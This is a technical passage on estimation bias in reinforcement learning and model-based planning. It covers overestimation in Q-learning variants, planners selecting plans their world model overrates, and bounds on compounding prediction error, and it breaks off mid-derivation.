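DQN is a version of Q-learning that plays Atari video games from screen images, with a neural network in place of the table. To keep the targets stable, DQN computes them with a second network, the target network, which is an older copy of the current one. DQN's target network both chooses and values the next action. In Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues let the current network choose and the target network value:

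$$r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{target}}\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_{\text{current}}(s',a')\big).$$

This requires no additional network, but the two networks are far from independent, so some upward bias remains. The two are identical right after each copy, when the method reduces to ordinary Q-learning. In a tuned version, van Hasselt and colleagues therefore copied the network every 30,000 steps instead of every 10,000.

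Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) compared predicted values with the returns that trained agents obtained, and found that DQN overestimated in all 49 games tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its estimates rose sharply, while Double DQN learned much more steadily. On a scale where random play scores 0 percent and a human tester scores 100 percent, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5 percent with DQN to 114.7 percent with Double DQN. When the agents started from positions taken from a human expert's games, the median rose from 47.5 to 88.4 percent.

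Since the games are deterministic, these errors came from the learning process rather than random rewards. Reducing them did not help in every game. DQN played Pong optimally despite slight overestimation, and Double DQN scored lower than DQN in some games, including Centipede, where the score fell from 63 to 21 percent.

### Taking the lower of several estimates

For robots with continuous movements, actor-critic methods train an actor network to output an action and a critic network to estimate its value. Training shifts the actor toward actions with higher critic values, so the actor gradually performs the maximization. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a small enough step in this direction also leads to overestimation. They measured the overestimation in DDPG, a standard actor-critic method, on two simulated walking tasks. The critic's average value over 10,000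 states was clearly higher than the average return from 1,000 episodes.

The Double DQN remedy barely helped, because the actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks are nearly the same. Training two actors and two critics, as in the original Double Q-learning, worked better but left some overestimation, since both critics learn from the same data and from each other's values. In some states, the second critic's value was even higher than the inflated value from the first. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, TD3, therefore takes the lower of the two:

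$$r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s',\pi(s')),\; Q_2(s',\pi(s'))\big).$$

An actor π trained on the first critic chooses the action, and both critics learn from the same target. For a fixed action and independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, the lower of the two estimates is too low by 0.56σ on average. The actor tends to choose overrated actions, which offsets some of this error, but the target is usually still too low. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes a later variant that reduces this underestimation by mixing the minimum of the two critics' estimates with their average.

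Maxmin Q-learning makes the strength of the correction adjustable. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, train N value functions, take the lowest of the N estimates for each action, and use these minimums both to choose the next action and to value it. For n equally good actions and Thrun and Schwartz's uniform errors, the bias in the target is

$$\gamma\varepsilon\,(1 - 2t), \qquad t = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{k}{k + 1/N}.$$

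With N = 1, this is Thrun and Schwartz's result. With five actions and γε = 1, the bias falls from 0.67 for one value function to 0.26 for two and almost exactly zero for three, then becomes −0.18 for four and −0.60 for ten. With 18 actions, the full set in Atari games, five value functions are needed to bring the bias close to zero. The right number of value functions therefore depends on the task. It also depends on how much data each one gets, because splitting the data among more value functions makes each one noisier.

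In Maxmin, adding value functions always makes the estimates more pessimistic. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* by training ten critics but using the lower value of only two, picked at random for each update. They prove for a table-based version that, if the critics' errors are independent and average zero, the average bias from one update depends on how many critics enter the minimum, not on how many are trained. Extra critics reduce the variance of the ensemble's average without making it more pessimistic.

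REDQ, a method from Chen and colleagues, makes 20 updates for every real step, which gets more out of limited data but also gives errors more chances to accumulate. Chen and colleagues tracked both the average bias and how much it varied between states and actions, because an even bias does not change which action looks best. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, a standard method that takes the minimum of two critics performed poorly with 20 updates per step, and its bias was very uneven and fluctuated during training. REDQ underestimated values by a small, steady amount that varied little between states and actions. On average over four simulated robots, REDQ scored 1.4 times as high as MBPO halfway through training and 1.1 times as high at the end. MBPO is a leading method that trains its value functions partly on data from a learned world model.

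For five equally good actions, the Maxmin formula with N = 2 gives an upward bias, yet REDQ underestimates when it takes the minimum of two critics. This is probably because its actor learns from the average of all ten critics, so the two that supply the value have little influence on which action is chosen. Training ten critics takes a lot of computation, so later work such as *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tried smaller ensembles.

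| Method | What chooses the next action | What values it | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, DQN | One value function | The same one | Upward |
| Double Q-learning | One of two tables | The other table | None or downward |
| Double DQN | Current network | Older copy of it | Upward, but smaller |
| TD3 | Actor trained on the first critic | Lower of two critics | Usually downward |
| Maxmin | Lowest of N estimates per action | The same minimums | Upward for small N, downward for large N |
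| REDQ | Actor trained on the average of ten critics | Lower of two random critics | Slightly downward in tests |

### A recent test of the original idea

Double DQN borrowed only one idea from Double Q-learning, which was to separate choosing an action from valuing it. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, also trained two value functions on each other's values, using different batches of data. In their standard version, DDQL, the two functions share every layer of one network except the last. They compared DDQL with Double DQN on 57 Atari games, five runs per game. To measure overestimation, they regularly paused training, let the agent play for 125,000 steps, and subtracted the average discounted return from the average predicted value.

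Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents never scored. DDQL reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and performed better in 47. Its overall score, averaged over the middle half of the runs, was 31 percent higher. DDQL makes half as many updates as Double DQN, which might slow the build-up of bias. But when Nagarajan and colleagues doubled DDQL's updates on a subset of 11 games, it still overestimated less. Halving Double DQN's updates on those games did not improve its scores.

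Making the value functions more independent reduced overestimation further but did not always help the agent. Two entirely separate networks often gave estimates that were too low, and the score was 23 percent above Double DQN's, a smaller gain than with a shared network. Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each value function its own store of past experience. This brought DDQL's overestimation close to zero on the 11 games but slightly lowered its score, and the version with separate networks did much worse. The researchers suggest that a shared network helps the agent learn useful features of the screen, and that separate data require each value function to generalize better.

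### When underestimation does harm

Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation far preferable to overestimation because the actor avoids underrated actions, so their errors do not spread through the policy. But avoiding these actions also means the agent collects little data that could correct the estimates. A downward bias of b in the target also spreads through bootstrapping and accumulates to b/(1−γ), just as an upward one does. When Chen and colleagues used Maxmin with more than three critics on Ant, the estimates became extremely low and learning became unstable.

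Lan and colleagues demonstrated this with a variant of Sutton and Barto's task. State B has eight actions, whose rewards are uniformly distributed within 1 of their mean. When the mean was −0.1, so that the agent should avoid B, Double Q-learning found the best policy fastest. When it was +0.1, ordinary Q-learning was fastest because overestimation drew the agent to B, while Double Q-learning settled on the wrong policy. Overestimation helped when the noisy part of the task was valuable and hurt when it was not.

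Maximization bias differs from deliberate optimism, a standard exploration technique that raises the estimated value of actions the agent has rarely tried. The bias can persist even for actions the agent has tried many times, as it did in roulette after 100,000 updates of every bet. Van Hasselt points out that a Double Q-learning agent can still explore optimistically if it starts with high values for all actions.

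A further objection is that a double method can get stuck at wrong values. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, construct a task with two states. In the first, the agent can stay and earn 1.1 per step, or earn 1 and move to the second state, where it earns 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, always staying is worth 110 and moving is worth 100. They assume that each update adds an error between −1 and 1 to every estimate, and look for values of the first state that the average update leaves unchanged. There are three:

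| Value of the first state | How often the agent chooses to stay |
|---|---|
| 100.16 | 62.2% |
| 101.16 | 92.9% |
| 110 | 100% |

If the first state has the value 110, staying looks better by 10, and errors of at most 1 cannot reverse that. If it has the value 100.16, staying looks worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, only 0.26 more than moving. The agent then moves 38 percent of the time because of the errors, and the average return from choosing this way is again 100.16. The low value therefore leads to poor choices, which keep the value low. Applying the average update repeatedly leads to 100.16 from any starting value below 101.16, and to 110 from any starting value above it.

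Van Hasselt's convergence proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that values are stored in a table and that step sizes shrink, so errors average out. Ren and colleagues instead assume errors that persist, as with a neural network. These errors can also move the learner out of a wrong solution, so Ren and colleagues expect slow learning more than permanent failure. They also found several such solutions for the clipped minimum in TD3, in a slightly different task. Whether ordinary Q-learning can have more than one solution was still an open question when they wrote.

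## How search selects the plans a model overrates

The basic optimizer's curse concerns a choice from a fixed list of options, but a planner generates its own options. In each round, a search such as CEM proposes new plans close to those that have scored best so far, so errors in the world model affect which plans the planner tries as well as which one it picks. Researchers use the term model exploitation when optimizing against a learned model produces behaviour that scores highly under the model but does badly in reality.

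### From logged data to an overrated plan

Suppose the robot arm's model was trained on a log of competent pushes, in which the gripper nearly always met the block squarely. The model predicts square contacts well. The log contains hardly any cases of a fast gripper clipping a corner, so predictions for those depend on how the network extrapolates, and the predicted outcome can be much worse or much better than the real one. The planner tries plans with both kinds of error and keeps those with the best predicted outcomes, which favours plans the model overrates.

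CEM then concentrates the search on plans the model overrates. Suppose six of the first 300 plans clip the corner, and the model wrongly predicts that this sends the block straight to the target. If the planner keeps ten elites, those six fill more than half the places. The next round draws plans around the average of the elites, so many more than six are likely to clip the corner, and after a few rounds every elite may do so. Drawing more plans does not average the error away, because nearly identical plans get nearly identical wrong predictions.

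*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) measured several of these steps on PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block. It compared two versions of a small world model, one trained only on demonstrations and the other also trained on the simulated outcomes of randomly altered actions. Both predicted the results of the recorded actions in held-out demonstrations about equally well. Under random actions, however, the demonstration-only model's error in the block's position was 14.8 pixels over ten steps, against 7.1 for the other. Pandya then used each model to choose among the same 256 plans in each of 1,911 states. The true cost of the chosen plan exceeded its predicted cost by an average of 5.9 with the demonstration-only model and 2.3 with the other, in units close to pixels.

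Both versions also contained a policy that could act without search. Pandya scored episodes by the largest share of the target that the block covered. Planning lowered this share from 72 percent under the policy to 44 percent with the demonstration-only model, but raised it from 71 to 78 percent with the model trained on broader data. Planning helped in the second case even though the model still severely overestimated the chosen plans, predicting 10.9 pixels of progress when they made 1.2.

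A simple identity shows how much harm prediction errors can do. Let $V(p)$ be the true return of a plan $p$ and $\hat V(p)$ its predicted return. If $\hat p$ is the plan with the highest prediction and $p^*$ is the best plan available, the regret is

$$V(p^*) - V(\hat p) = \big[V(p^*) - \hat V(p^*)\big] + \big[\hat V(p^*) - \hat V(\hat p)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat p) - V(\hat p)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat p$ has the highest prediction. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the model underrates the best plan plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. For the fast and slow pushes, the brackets are 11 − 12 = −1, 12 − 14 = −2 and 14 − 9 = 5, which add up to the regret of 2.

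Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) prove a version of this for policies in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. As the set of policies a planner may choose from expands, the best policy in it can only improve, but the largest prediction error can only grow, so a wider choice can lead to worse behaviour when the model is inaccurate. They call this planner overfitting because it resembles a flexible statistical model fitting the noise in a small dataset.

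### A game inside a neural network

Researchers worried about errors in learned models long before today's world models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) cites a 1996 paper by Jeff Schneider on using a model's uncertainty estimates to learn control safely. The best-known demonstration of exploitation is in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), where Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a video game.

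The game was a scenario from Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the agent has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded random play and trained one network to compress each frame into a short code. They trained a second, recurrent network to predict the next code and whether the agent would die. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust a small controller to survive as long as possible in this model of the game, and tested the controller in the real game.

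The recurrent network outputs a probability distribution for the next code, and a setting called temperature determines how randomly the model draws from it. At a low temperature, the model nearly always produces a likely next frame. At a high temperature, fireballs move less predictably and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason.

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
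|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller survived almost to the limit inside the model but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber saw the agent move in ways that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, which is impossible in the real game. The controller also received the recurrent network's internal state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

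Noise made these tricks less reliable. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored higher in the real game than in the model, so the model now underestimated it. Its real score was also the highest of the five. Scores inside the model fell steadily as temperature rose, so finding the best temperature required testing in the real game.

### Testing whether the search or the score failed

If a controller nearly reaches the maximum score inside its model, too little search is clearly not the problem. The cause is harder to identify when a planner fails at a task. In their known-solution test, Jia and colleagues classify this as a search failure if a known solution would have scored better than every plan the planner tried, and as a scoring failure otherwise. They usually create tasks with known solutions by replaying 30 actions from a demonstration in a simulator and using the final image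 as the goal.

To check the test, Jia and colleagues took 64 PushT tasks and ran 900 of the planner's candidates for each one in the simulator. The candidate with the lowest predicted cost solved 44 tasks, meaning that both the block and the pusher ended close to their goal positions. Perfect selection from the same candidates would have solved 47. Better scoring could therefore have fixed only 3 of the 20 failures, the same 3 that the test had labelled scoring failures. When the researchers added 100 slightly altered copies of the known solution to each task's candidates, the plan with the lowest predicted cost succeeded in 63 of the 64 tasks. This suggests that most of the original failures occurred because the search had not produced a good plan.

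The test results differed greatly across four simulated environments. In Wall, an agent has to pass through the only door in a wall. In Metaworld, a robot arm handles objects such as doors and taps, and in RoboCasa it works in a kitchen. V-JEPA-2-AC is a world model with a billion parameters, trained on data from real robots.

| Environment | World model | Tasks | Failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
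| PushT | DINO-WM | 96 | 34 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 96 | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 64 | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 112 | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 112 | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 90 | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 90 | 10 | 0 |

Jia and colleagues explain the contrast with their decomposition of the predicted cost into the cost of the real outcome and an error, $c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a)$. The known solution $\bar a$ reaches the goal, so its real cost is 0. In a scoring failure, some plan $a$ that the planner tried has a predicted cost no higher than that of the known solution. Rearranging $c(a) \le c(\bar a)$ gives

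$$\epsilon(\bar a) - \epsilon(a) \;\ge\; c_{\text{real}}(a).$$

The two errors must therefore differ by at least the gap between the plans' real costs. In one Metaworld task, the arm had to open a door. The model predicted a cost of 1.00 for the known solution, whose real cost was 0, an error of +1.00. It predicted 0.79 for CEM's best plan, but the door opened much less than expected and the real cost was 1.67, an error of −0.88. The errors differ by 1.88, more than the gap of 1.67.

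If the errors are small compared with the gaps between good and bad plans, they cannot make a bad plan look better than a good one, so a failure means that the planner tried no good plan. Jia and colleagues prove a bound on how small the errors must be, assuming that they average zero, have tails no heavier than a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and are independent of the real costs. With 9,000 candidates, their formula requires a gap of about 10σ to be 95 percent certain that a failure came from the search. When the errors are large and the N candidates are about equally good, the lowest predicted cost is too low by about σ√(2 log N), and the planner mostly picks whichever plan the model overrates most.

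The proofs assume that the set of candidates does not depend on the errors, but CEM violates this assumption by resampling. Jia and colleagues therefore use the theory to generate predictions to test. Their own measurements also cast doubt on some of its assumptions. On RoboCasa, the errors of candidate plans tended to grow with distance from the nearest demonstration, with a rank correlation of 0.39 for DINO-WM and 0.56 for V-JEPA-2-AC, so σ is larger for unusual plans. For DINO-WM, a median of 64 percent of the squared prediction error was common to all candidates for a task and so could not change their order.

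### Why the planner fails on Metaworld

The Metaworld failures could have come from a poor cost function, for example one that ignores the position of the hand. To test this, Jia and colleagues executed several plans per task and applied the same cost function to the real final image. They measured how well it separated successes from failures by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. With DINO-WM, the AUROC was 0.94 on real outcomes and 0.54 on predictions, so the fault lay in the predictions rather than the cost function.

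Comparing plans for the same task makes the effect of selection clearer. In pairs of one successful and one failed plan, the cost computed from real outcomes was lower for the successful plan 98 percent of the time. With predicted outcomes, this was true only 25 percent of the time. Random errors alone would reduce the figure to about 50 percent. It fell further because CEM had searched for plans with low predicted costs, so its failed plans had some of the lowest. In all 68 tasks where CEM's lowest-cost plan failed, the real cost was higher than the predicted one, by a median factor of 2.3.

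Choosing by predicted cost also worked poorly when CEM had not generated the candidates. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved 30 short action sequences from demonstrations. At least one sequence worked in 95 percent of the tasks, and choosing by the cost of real outcomes solved 80 percent. Choosing by predicted cost solved 50 percent with DINO-WM and 52 percent with JEPA-WM, little better than the 45 percent for a random pick. In the tasks where DINO-WM ranked the sequences least accurately, success fell from 42 to 32 percent as the number of candidates grew.

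### What a larger search changes

If the explanation is right, more search should help on PushT but mainly find plans with larger prediction errors on Metaworld. Jia and colleagues ran CEM with 1,200 plans per round instead of 300 and compared the lowest-cost plans from the two searches. Arrows in the table go from the 300-plan search to the 1,200-plan search. Costs are medians, and the correlation is between each task's drop in predicted cost and its drop in real cost.

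| | PushT, DINO-WM | PushT, JEPA-WM | Metaworld, DINO-WM | Metaworld, JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.067 → 0.059 | 0.081 → 0.072 | 0.317 → 0.308 | 0.345 → 0.335 |
| Real cost | 0.170 → 0.126 | 0.112 → 0.109 | 0.628 → 0.667 | 0.664 → 0.664 |
| Rank correlation of the changes | 0.51 | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Tasks solved | 62 → 70 of 96 | 68 → 70 of 96 | 45 → 43 of 112 | 27 → 34 of 112 |

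On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of the 112 tasks with either model but did not improve the real outcomes. On PushT with DINO-WM, a larger search did find plans that worked better in reality. The planner overestimated its plans there too, with a median real cost more than twice the predicted one, but overestimation was not the main reason it failed.

The results for JEPA-WM are less clear. On Metaworld, its planner solved seven more tasks overall with the larger search, although the theory predicted little or no gain. This difference could be chance (p = 0.21), and in 9 of the 15 newly solved tasks the hand or the object ended within half a centimetre of the 5 cm limit for success. The correlations differ between PushT and Metaworld in the predicted direction, but for JEPA-WM the 95 percent interval for the difference includes zero (−0.10 to 0.61).

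Searching less did not stop the planner from choosing overrated plans. On 28 Metaworld development tasks, Jia and colleagues cut the number of plans CEM considered per round to 60 and then to 30. With DINO-WM, the number of solved tasks fell from 13 to 9 in both cases, and every failure was still a scoring failure. Even a total of 450 evaluations was enough to find a plan with a lower predicted cost than the known solution.

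### Changing only the model

PushT is two-dimensional with simple physics, while Metaworld is three-dimensional, so the type of failure might depend only on the environment. To rule this out, Jia and colleagues kept PushT and the planner but stored the model's prediction network at lower numerical precision, which adds rounding errors. They applied the known-solution test to 32 tasks. On 96 other tasks, they started CEM from retrieved demonstration sequences, which should help only if the model's predictions can distinguish good plans from bad ones.

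| Precision | Scoring share of failures, DINO-WM | Scoring share of failures, JEPA-WM | Solved from demonstrations, DINO-WM | Solved from demonstrations, JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 33% | 86 | 85 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 0% | 57 | 85 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 38% | 44 | 86 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 73% | 6 | 67 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

As the model gets worse, scoring failures increasingly replace search failures, although some of these shares are based on very few cases. At full precision, they correspond to 2 of 9 failures for DINO-WM and 2 of 6 for JEPA-WM. Averaging the 30 nearest demonstration sequences, without using the model, solved 53 tasks at every precision, far fewer than the model-based search solved at full precision but far more than it solved at 3 bits.

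Pandya's planner also scored plans poorly on PushT. Replacing its predicted scores with exact ones from the simulator raised coverage of the target by 12.2 percentage points, while using exact states to propose plans brought no detectable gain. The training data may explain why the full-precision DINO-WM gave different results. Pandya used 206 demonstrations, whereas the public data behind DINO-WM contain 185 demonstrations with 101 noisy variants of each, which probably cover many more clumsy pushes.

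The known-solution test's label does not fully explain a failure. In a scoring failure, the search may also have missed a good plan, and a larger search may not fix a search failure. The evidence for search failures comes from two simple two-dimensional tasks, and all the tests used simulators. The RoboCasa tasks were mostly easy reaching movements, and a robot that did not move solved 69 of the 90.

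With DINO-WM, the labels predicted better than chance which use of demonstrations would help with an individual failure (p < 0.001), but with JEPA-WM they did not do so reliably (p = 0.29). Jia and colleagues found that comparing the methods' success rates directly leads to the same choices, so the test is mainly useful for explaining those choices.

### Failing with perfect predictions

A planner can also fail without overestimating anything. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chain of states that has a reward only at the end. In every state, one action moves the agent forward, and all the others send it to a state it can never leave. The planner has a perfect dynamics model and a perfect value function. It draws m random action sequences of length n and picks the one with the highest score.

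Any sequence with a single wrong action ends in the dead end and correctly scores zero. With A actions per state, one sequence in $A^n$ avoids it, so the probability that the planner finds at least one good sequence is

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\Big)^m.$$

With 10 actions and 1,000 samples, this probability is 0.63 for sequences of 3 steps, 0.10 for 4 steps, 0.01 for 5 and $10^{-7}$ for 10. Reaching 0.63 at 10 steps would take ten billion samples. CEM would not help much, because while every plan scores zero, the elites contain no information about where to search next. The agent could solve the problem without search by always taking the action with the highest value. The difficulty comes from sampling whole sequences at random, and in practice planners reduce it by using a learned policy to propose some of the candidates.

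*IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports search failures with exact dynamics on two more realistic tasks. The experiment kept a planner's cost function and its CEM budget of 300 plans for 30 rounds, but replaced the learned predictions with runs of the true environment. In Two-Room, where an agent must pass through a doorway, the success rate was 87.7 percent with the learned model and 85.5 percent with the true dynamics. In OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a block to a target, it rose from 66.2 to 76.8 percent with the true dynamics.

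The planner planned in two stages per episode. In 86 of the 87 failures in Two-Room and 127 of the 139 in OGBench-Cube, neither stage's set of candidates contained a plan that reached the goal. When a set did contain such plans, they usually made up more than 90 percent of it, and the cost function almost always ranked one of them first. This suggests that CEM either concentrated its samples in the right region or missed that region. Better predictions removed about a third of the failures in OGBench-Cube and none in Two-Room. Gao and colleagues improved the results much more by also using demonstrations to guide the search, which raised the success rates to 99.2 and 94.7 percent.

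Exact predictions do not help either if the planner's objective is misleading. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested a planner that looks five steps ahead and chooses the actions that bring the predicted state closest to a goal. With the real simulator as a perfect model, the planner succeeded in 92 percent of cases on 16 Metaworld tasks when the goal was a state five steps away, but in only 41 percent when it was 20 steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40 percent of cases at the longer distance, so better predictions could have added almost nothing.

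Distance to a goal can be a poor measure of progress. A gripper may have to move away from an object to get into position for grasping it, and a planner that predicts only five steps ahead detects only the increase in distance. Good and bad plans can also end about equally far from a remote goal. Letting the learned prediction network predict all the way to the goal extended the distance over which the planner could rank actions reliably, but making the network 81 times larger did not.

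In the official version of the Metaworld tasks, the goal lies 100 steps away but each plan covers only 30, which also affects the known-solution test. Jia and colleagues found that in the 44 failures on these tasks, the expert's first 30 actions never had a lower cost than CEM's candidates. Because no plan could have reached the goal, they drew their conclusions about prediction errors from the shorter tasks instead.

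Scoring a plan at the wrong point can cause similar failures. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners that execute only the first part of each plan before planning again, but score the state predicted for the end of the whole plan. Scoring the state predicted for the end of the executed part instead fixed the failures on PushT and Two-Room. Under the original scoring, researchers could have blamed these failures on a model that was usable.

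### Equal average error, unequal plans

People who build world models usually report their average prediction error. Pandya's two models had almost the same error on recorded actions, yet planning did better than the policy with one model and worse with the other. *Not All Errors Matter*, by Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), isolates another reason an average can mislead: only some parts of the state affect the decision.

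Wang and colleagues used a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. The six that matter give the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent carries the key and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions such as a coloured light and randomly moving objects. They made models by adding noise of chosen strength to the true dynamics of either group of numbers. A model with noise only on the distractions had a total error of 0.151, and its planner reached the goal in 97 percent of episodes, as often as with exact dynamics. A model with most of its noise on the important numbers had a total error of 0.152 and a success rate of 37 percent.

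Wang and colleagues propose a measure that they call decision-relevant prediction error. It averages squared errors over H predicted steps, with a weight $w_j$ for each number in the state:

$$E\Big[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2\Big].$$

The weighted error gives each number in the state a weight proportional to how much the best achievable return changes, on average, when only that number changes. The weight is 0.29 for the agent's horizontal position, 0.10 for the state of the door and zero for every distraction. Equal weights would give the ordinary total error. Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with planning success, while the weighted error had one of −0.84.

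The weights depend on the task. When Wang and colleagues let the coloured light determine which of two goals was safe, a previously irrelevant number became crucial, and the ranking of the models reversed. Small errors can be harmless even in numbers that matter, because the planner rounds positions to whole grid cells. It makes the same decision as long as the error does not move the agent or the key into a different cell.

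Relevance was unusually easy to handle in this experiment because the researchers knew the exact value of every state and their planner ignored the distractions by design. When they estimated the weights from a learned model, as a practitioner would have to, the method did not work well. Planners with goal images, by contrast, score plans by comparing whole images, so an error in the predicted background can change the order of plans even when it has nothing to do with the task.

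### A much shorter search

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes a planner that searches far less than CEM does. It improves its actions by gradient ascent, calculating how the predicted return would change with each action and moving the actions in the direction of steepest increase. This could lead it directly to actions for which the model's predictions are wrong.

The search is very short. The planner starts with five action sequences from a trained policy and improves each with a single gradient step. Over a horizon of three steps, this takes 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 model evaluations per decision, compared with 512 × 6 × 3 = 9,216 for the MPPI search in TD-MPC2. The planner also subtracts a penalty from plans on which several value functions disagree. The chosen plan therefore probably stays close to what the policy would have done, where the model is likely to have more data. On 24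 simulated control tasks, this short search still improved considerably on the policy alone and could outperform planners that sample many more plans.

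## How errors grow along a predicted trajectory

A planner that looks ten steps ahead feeds the model its own output nine times. The predicted position of the block after the first step becomes the input for the second, so the second prediction starts from a slightly wrong position and adds its own error. Researchers call this compounding error. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes it as a problem for decisions as well as predictions, because a planner may pick trajectories whose accumulated errors make them look good. Longer plans thus cause overestimation both because the predictions get worse and because the planner has more plans to choose from.

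### From one step to many

Suppose that a prediction made from a correct state is wrong by at most e. Suppose also that the model stretches differences by at most a factor L, so that two states a distance d apart lead to predictions at most Ld apart. L is called the model's Lipschitz constant. If the predicted state is off by $d_k$ after k steps, the next prediction starts $d_k$ away from the true state. This moves it by at most $L d_k$, and the model's own error adds at most e, so $d_{k+1} \le L d_k + e$. Starting from a correct state, it follows that

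$$d_k \;\le\; e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

With e = 0.01 metres, or 1 cm per step, the bound grows as follows:

| L | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.034 m | 0.045 m | 0.050 m |
| 1 | 0.05 m | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| 1.2 | 0.074 m | 0.26 m | 12 m |

When L is below 1, old errors fade and the total never exceeds e/(1−L), as when friction brings a sliding block to rest. When L is above 1, errors grow exponentially. This can happen when the gripper touches a corner of the block, since a tiny difference in where it lands determines whether the block slides or spins.

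Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the bound for random dynamics too. They measure the error between two probability distributions as the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. They also show that L can be the smaller of two constants, the model's and the real world's. The bound with the model's constant uses one-step errors at the states the plan really visits, while the bound with the real world's constant uses errors at the predicted states. They assume an error of at most e everywhere, so both versions hold. A learned model is usually that accurate only near its training data, and a planner can choose actions that lead elsewhere.

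The bound is exact for some linear models, in which every error points in the same direction. Errors in random directions partly cancel. If L = 1 and the errors are independent, average zero, and are typically 1 cm per step, the typical error after ten steps is about 3 cm instead of 10 cm.

State errors then turn into reward errors. If the reward changes by at most K per unit of distance, and the reward model adds an error of at most r at each step, then with L = 1 and no discounting the predicted return of an H-step plan is wrong by at most

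$$K e\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2} + rH.$$

Going from 10 steps to 20 doubles the second term but multiplies the first by more than four, from 45Ke to 190Ke. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same pattern, quadratic in the horizon for transition errors and linear for reward errors. For a task that never ends, Asadi and colleagues bound the error in the discounted return by

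$$\frac{\gamma K e}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)}.$$

They state this bound for L below 1/2, but the sum behind it converges whenever γL < 1. With K = 1, e = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 0.79 for L = 0.8 and 3.8 for L = 1. For L = 1.2 there is no finite bound, because errors can grow by 20 percent per step while discounting shrinks them by only 5 percent.

Since the growth factor matters as much as the one-step error, a model with a smaller one-step error can be worse for long plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports such a case in a reproduction of LeWorldModel, a world model tested on the Two-Room task. Of three saved versions of the model, the one with the smallest one-step error was the worst planner for distant goals. Success ranged from 12 to 54 percent under one step limit and from 14 to 80 percent under another, depending on the version and the distance to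 the goal. The suggested explanation is near-maximal movements by the planner rather than compounding error. A more accurate model may lead the planner to choose these movements by giving it sharper differences in cost, and they are not penalised until the end of the plan, when the cost is computed.

### Choosing among longer plans

The bounds so far apply to any fixed plan. To see what selecting among plans adds, suppose the agent has A actions at every step and all plans are equally good. Each plan is a path through a tree in which every branch is one action. The predicted reward on each branch has an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation s.

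The error of an H-step plan is the sum of H such errors. It has mean zero, so the model does not overrate the average plan at all, and its variance is $v = s^2H$. There are $N = A^H$ plans, with errors $X_1, \dots, X_N$. For any t > 0, Jensen's inequality and the fact that one term of a positive sum cannot exceed the whole sum give

$$e^{\,t\,E[\max_i X_i]} \;\le\; E\big[e^{\,t\max_i X_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} E\big[e^{\,tX_i}\big] \;=\; N e^{\,t^2v/2}.$$

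Taking logarithms and dividing by t leaves $E[\max_i X_i] \le (\log N)/t + tv/2$. The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log N / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log N}$. Inserting v and N gives

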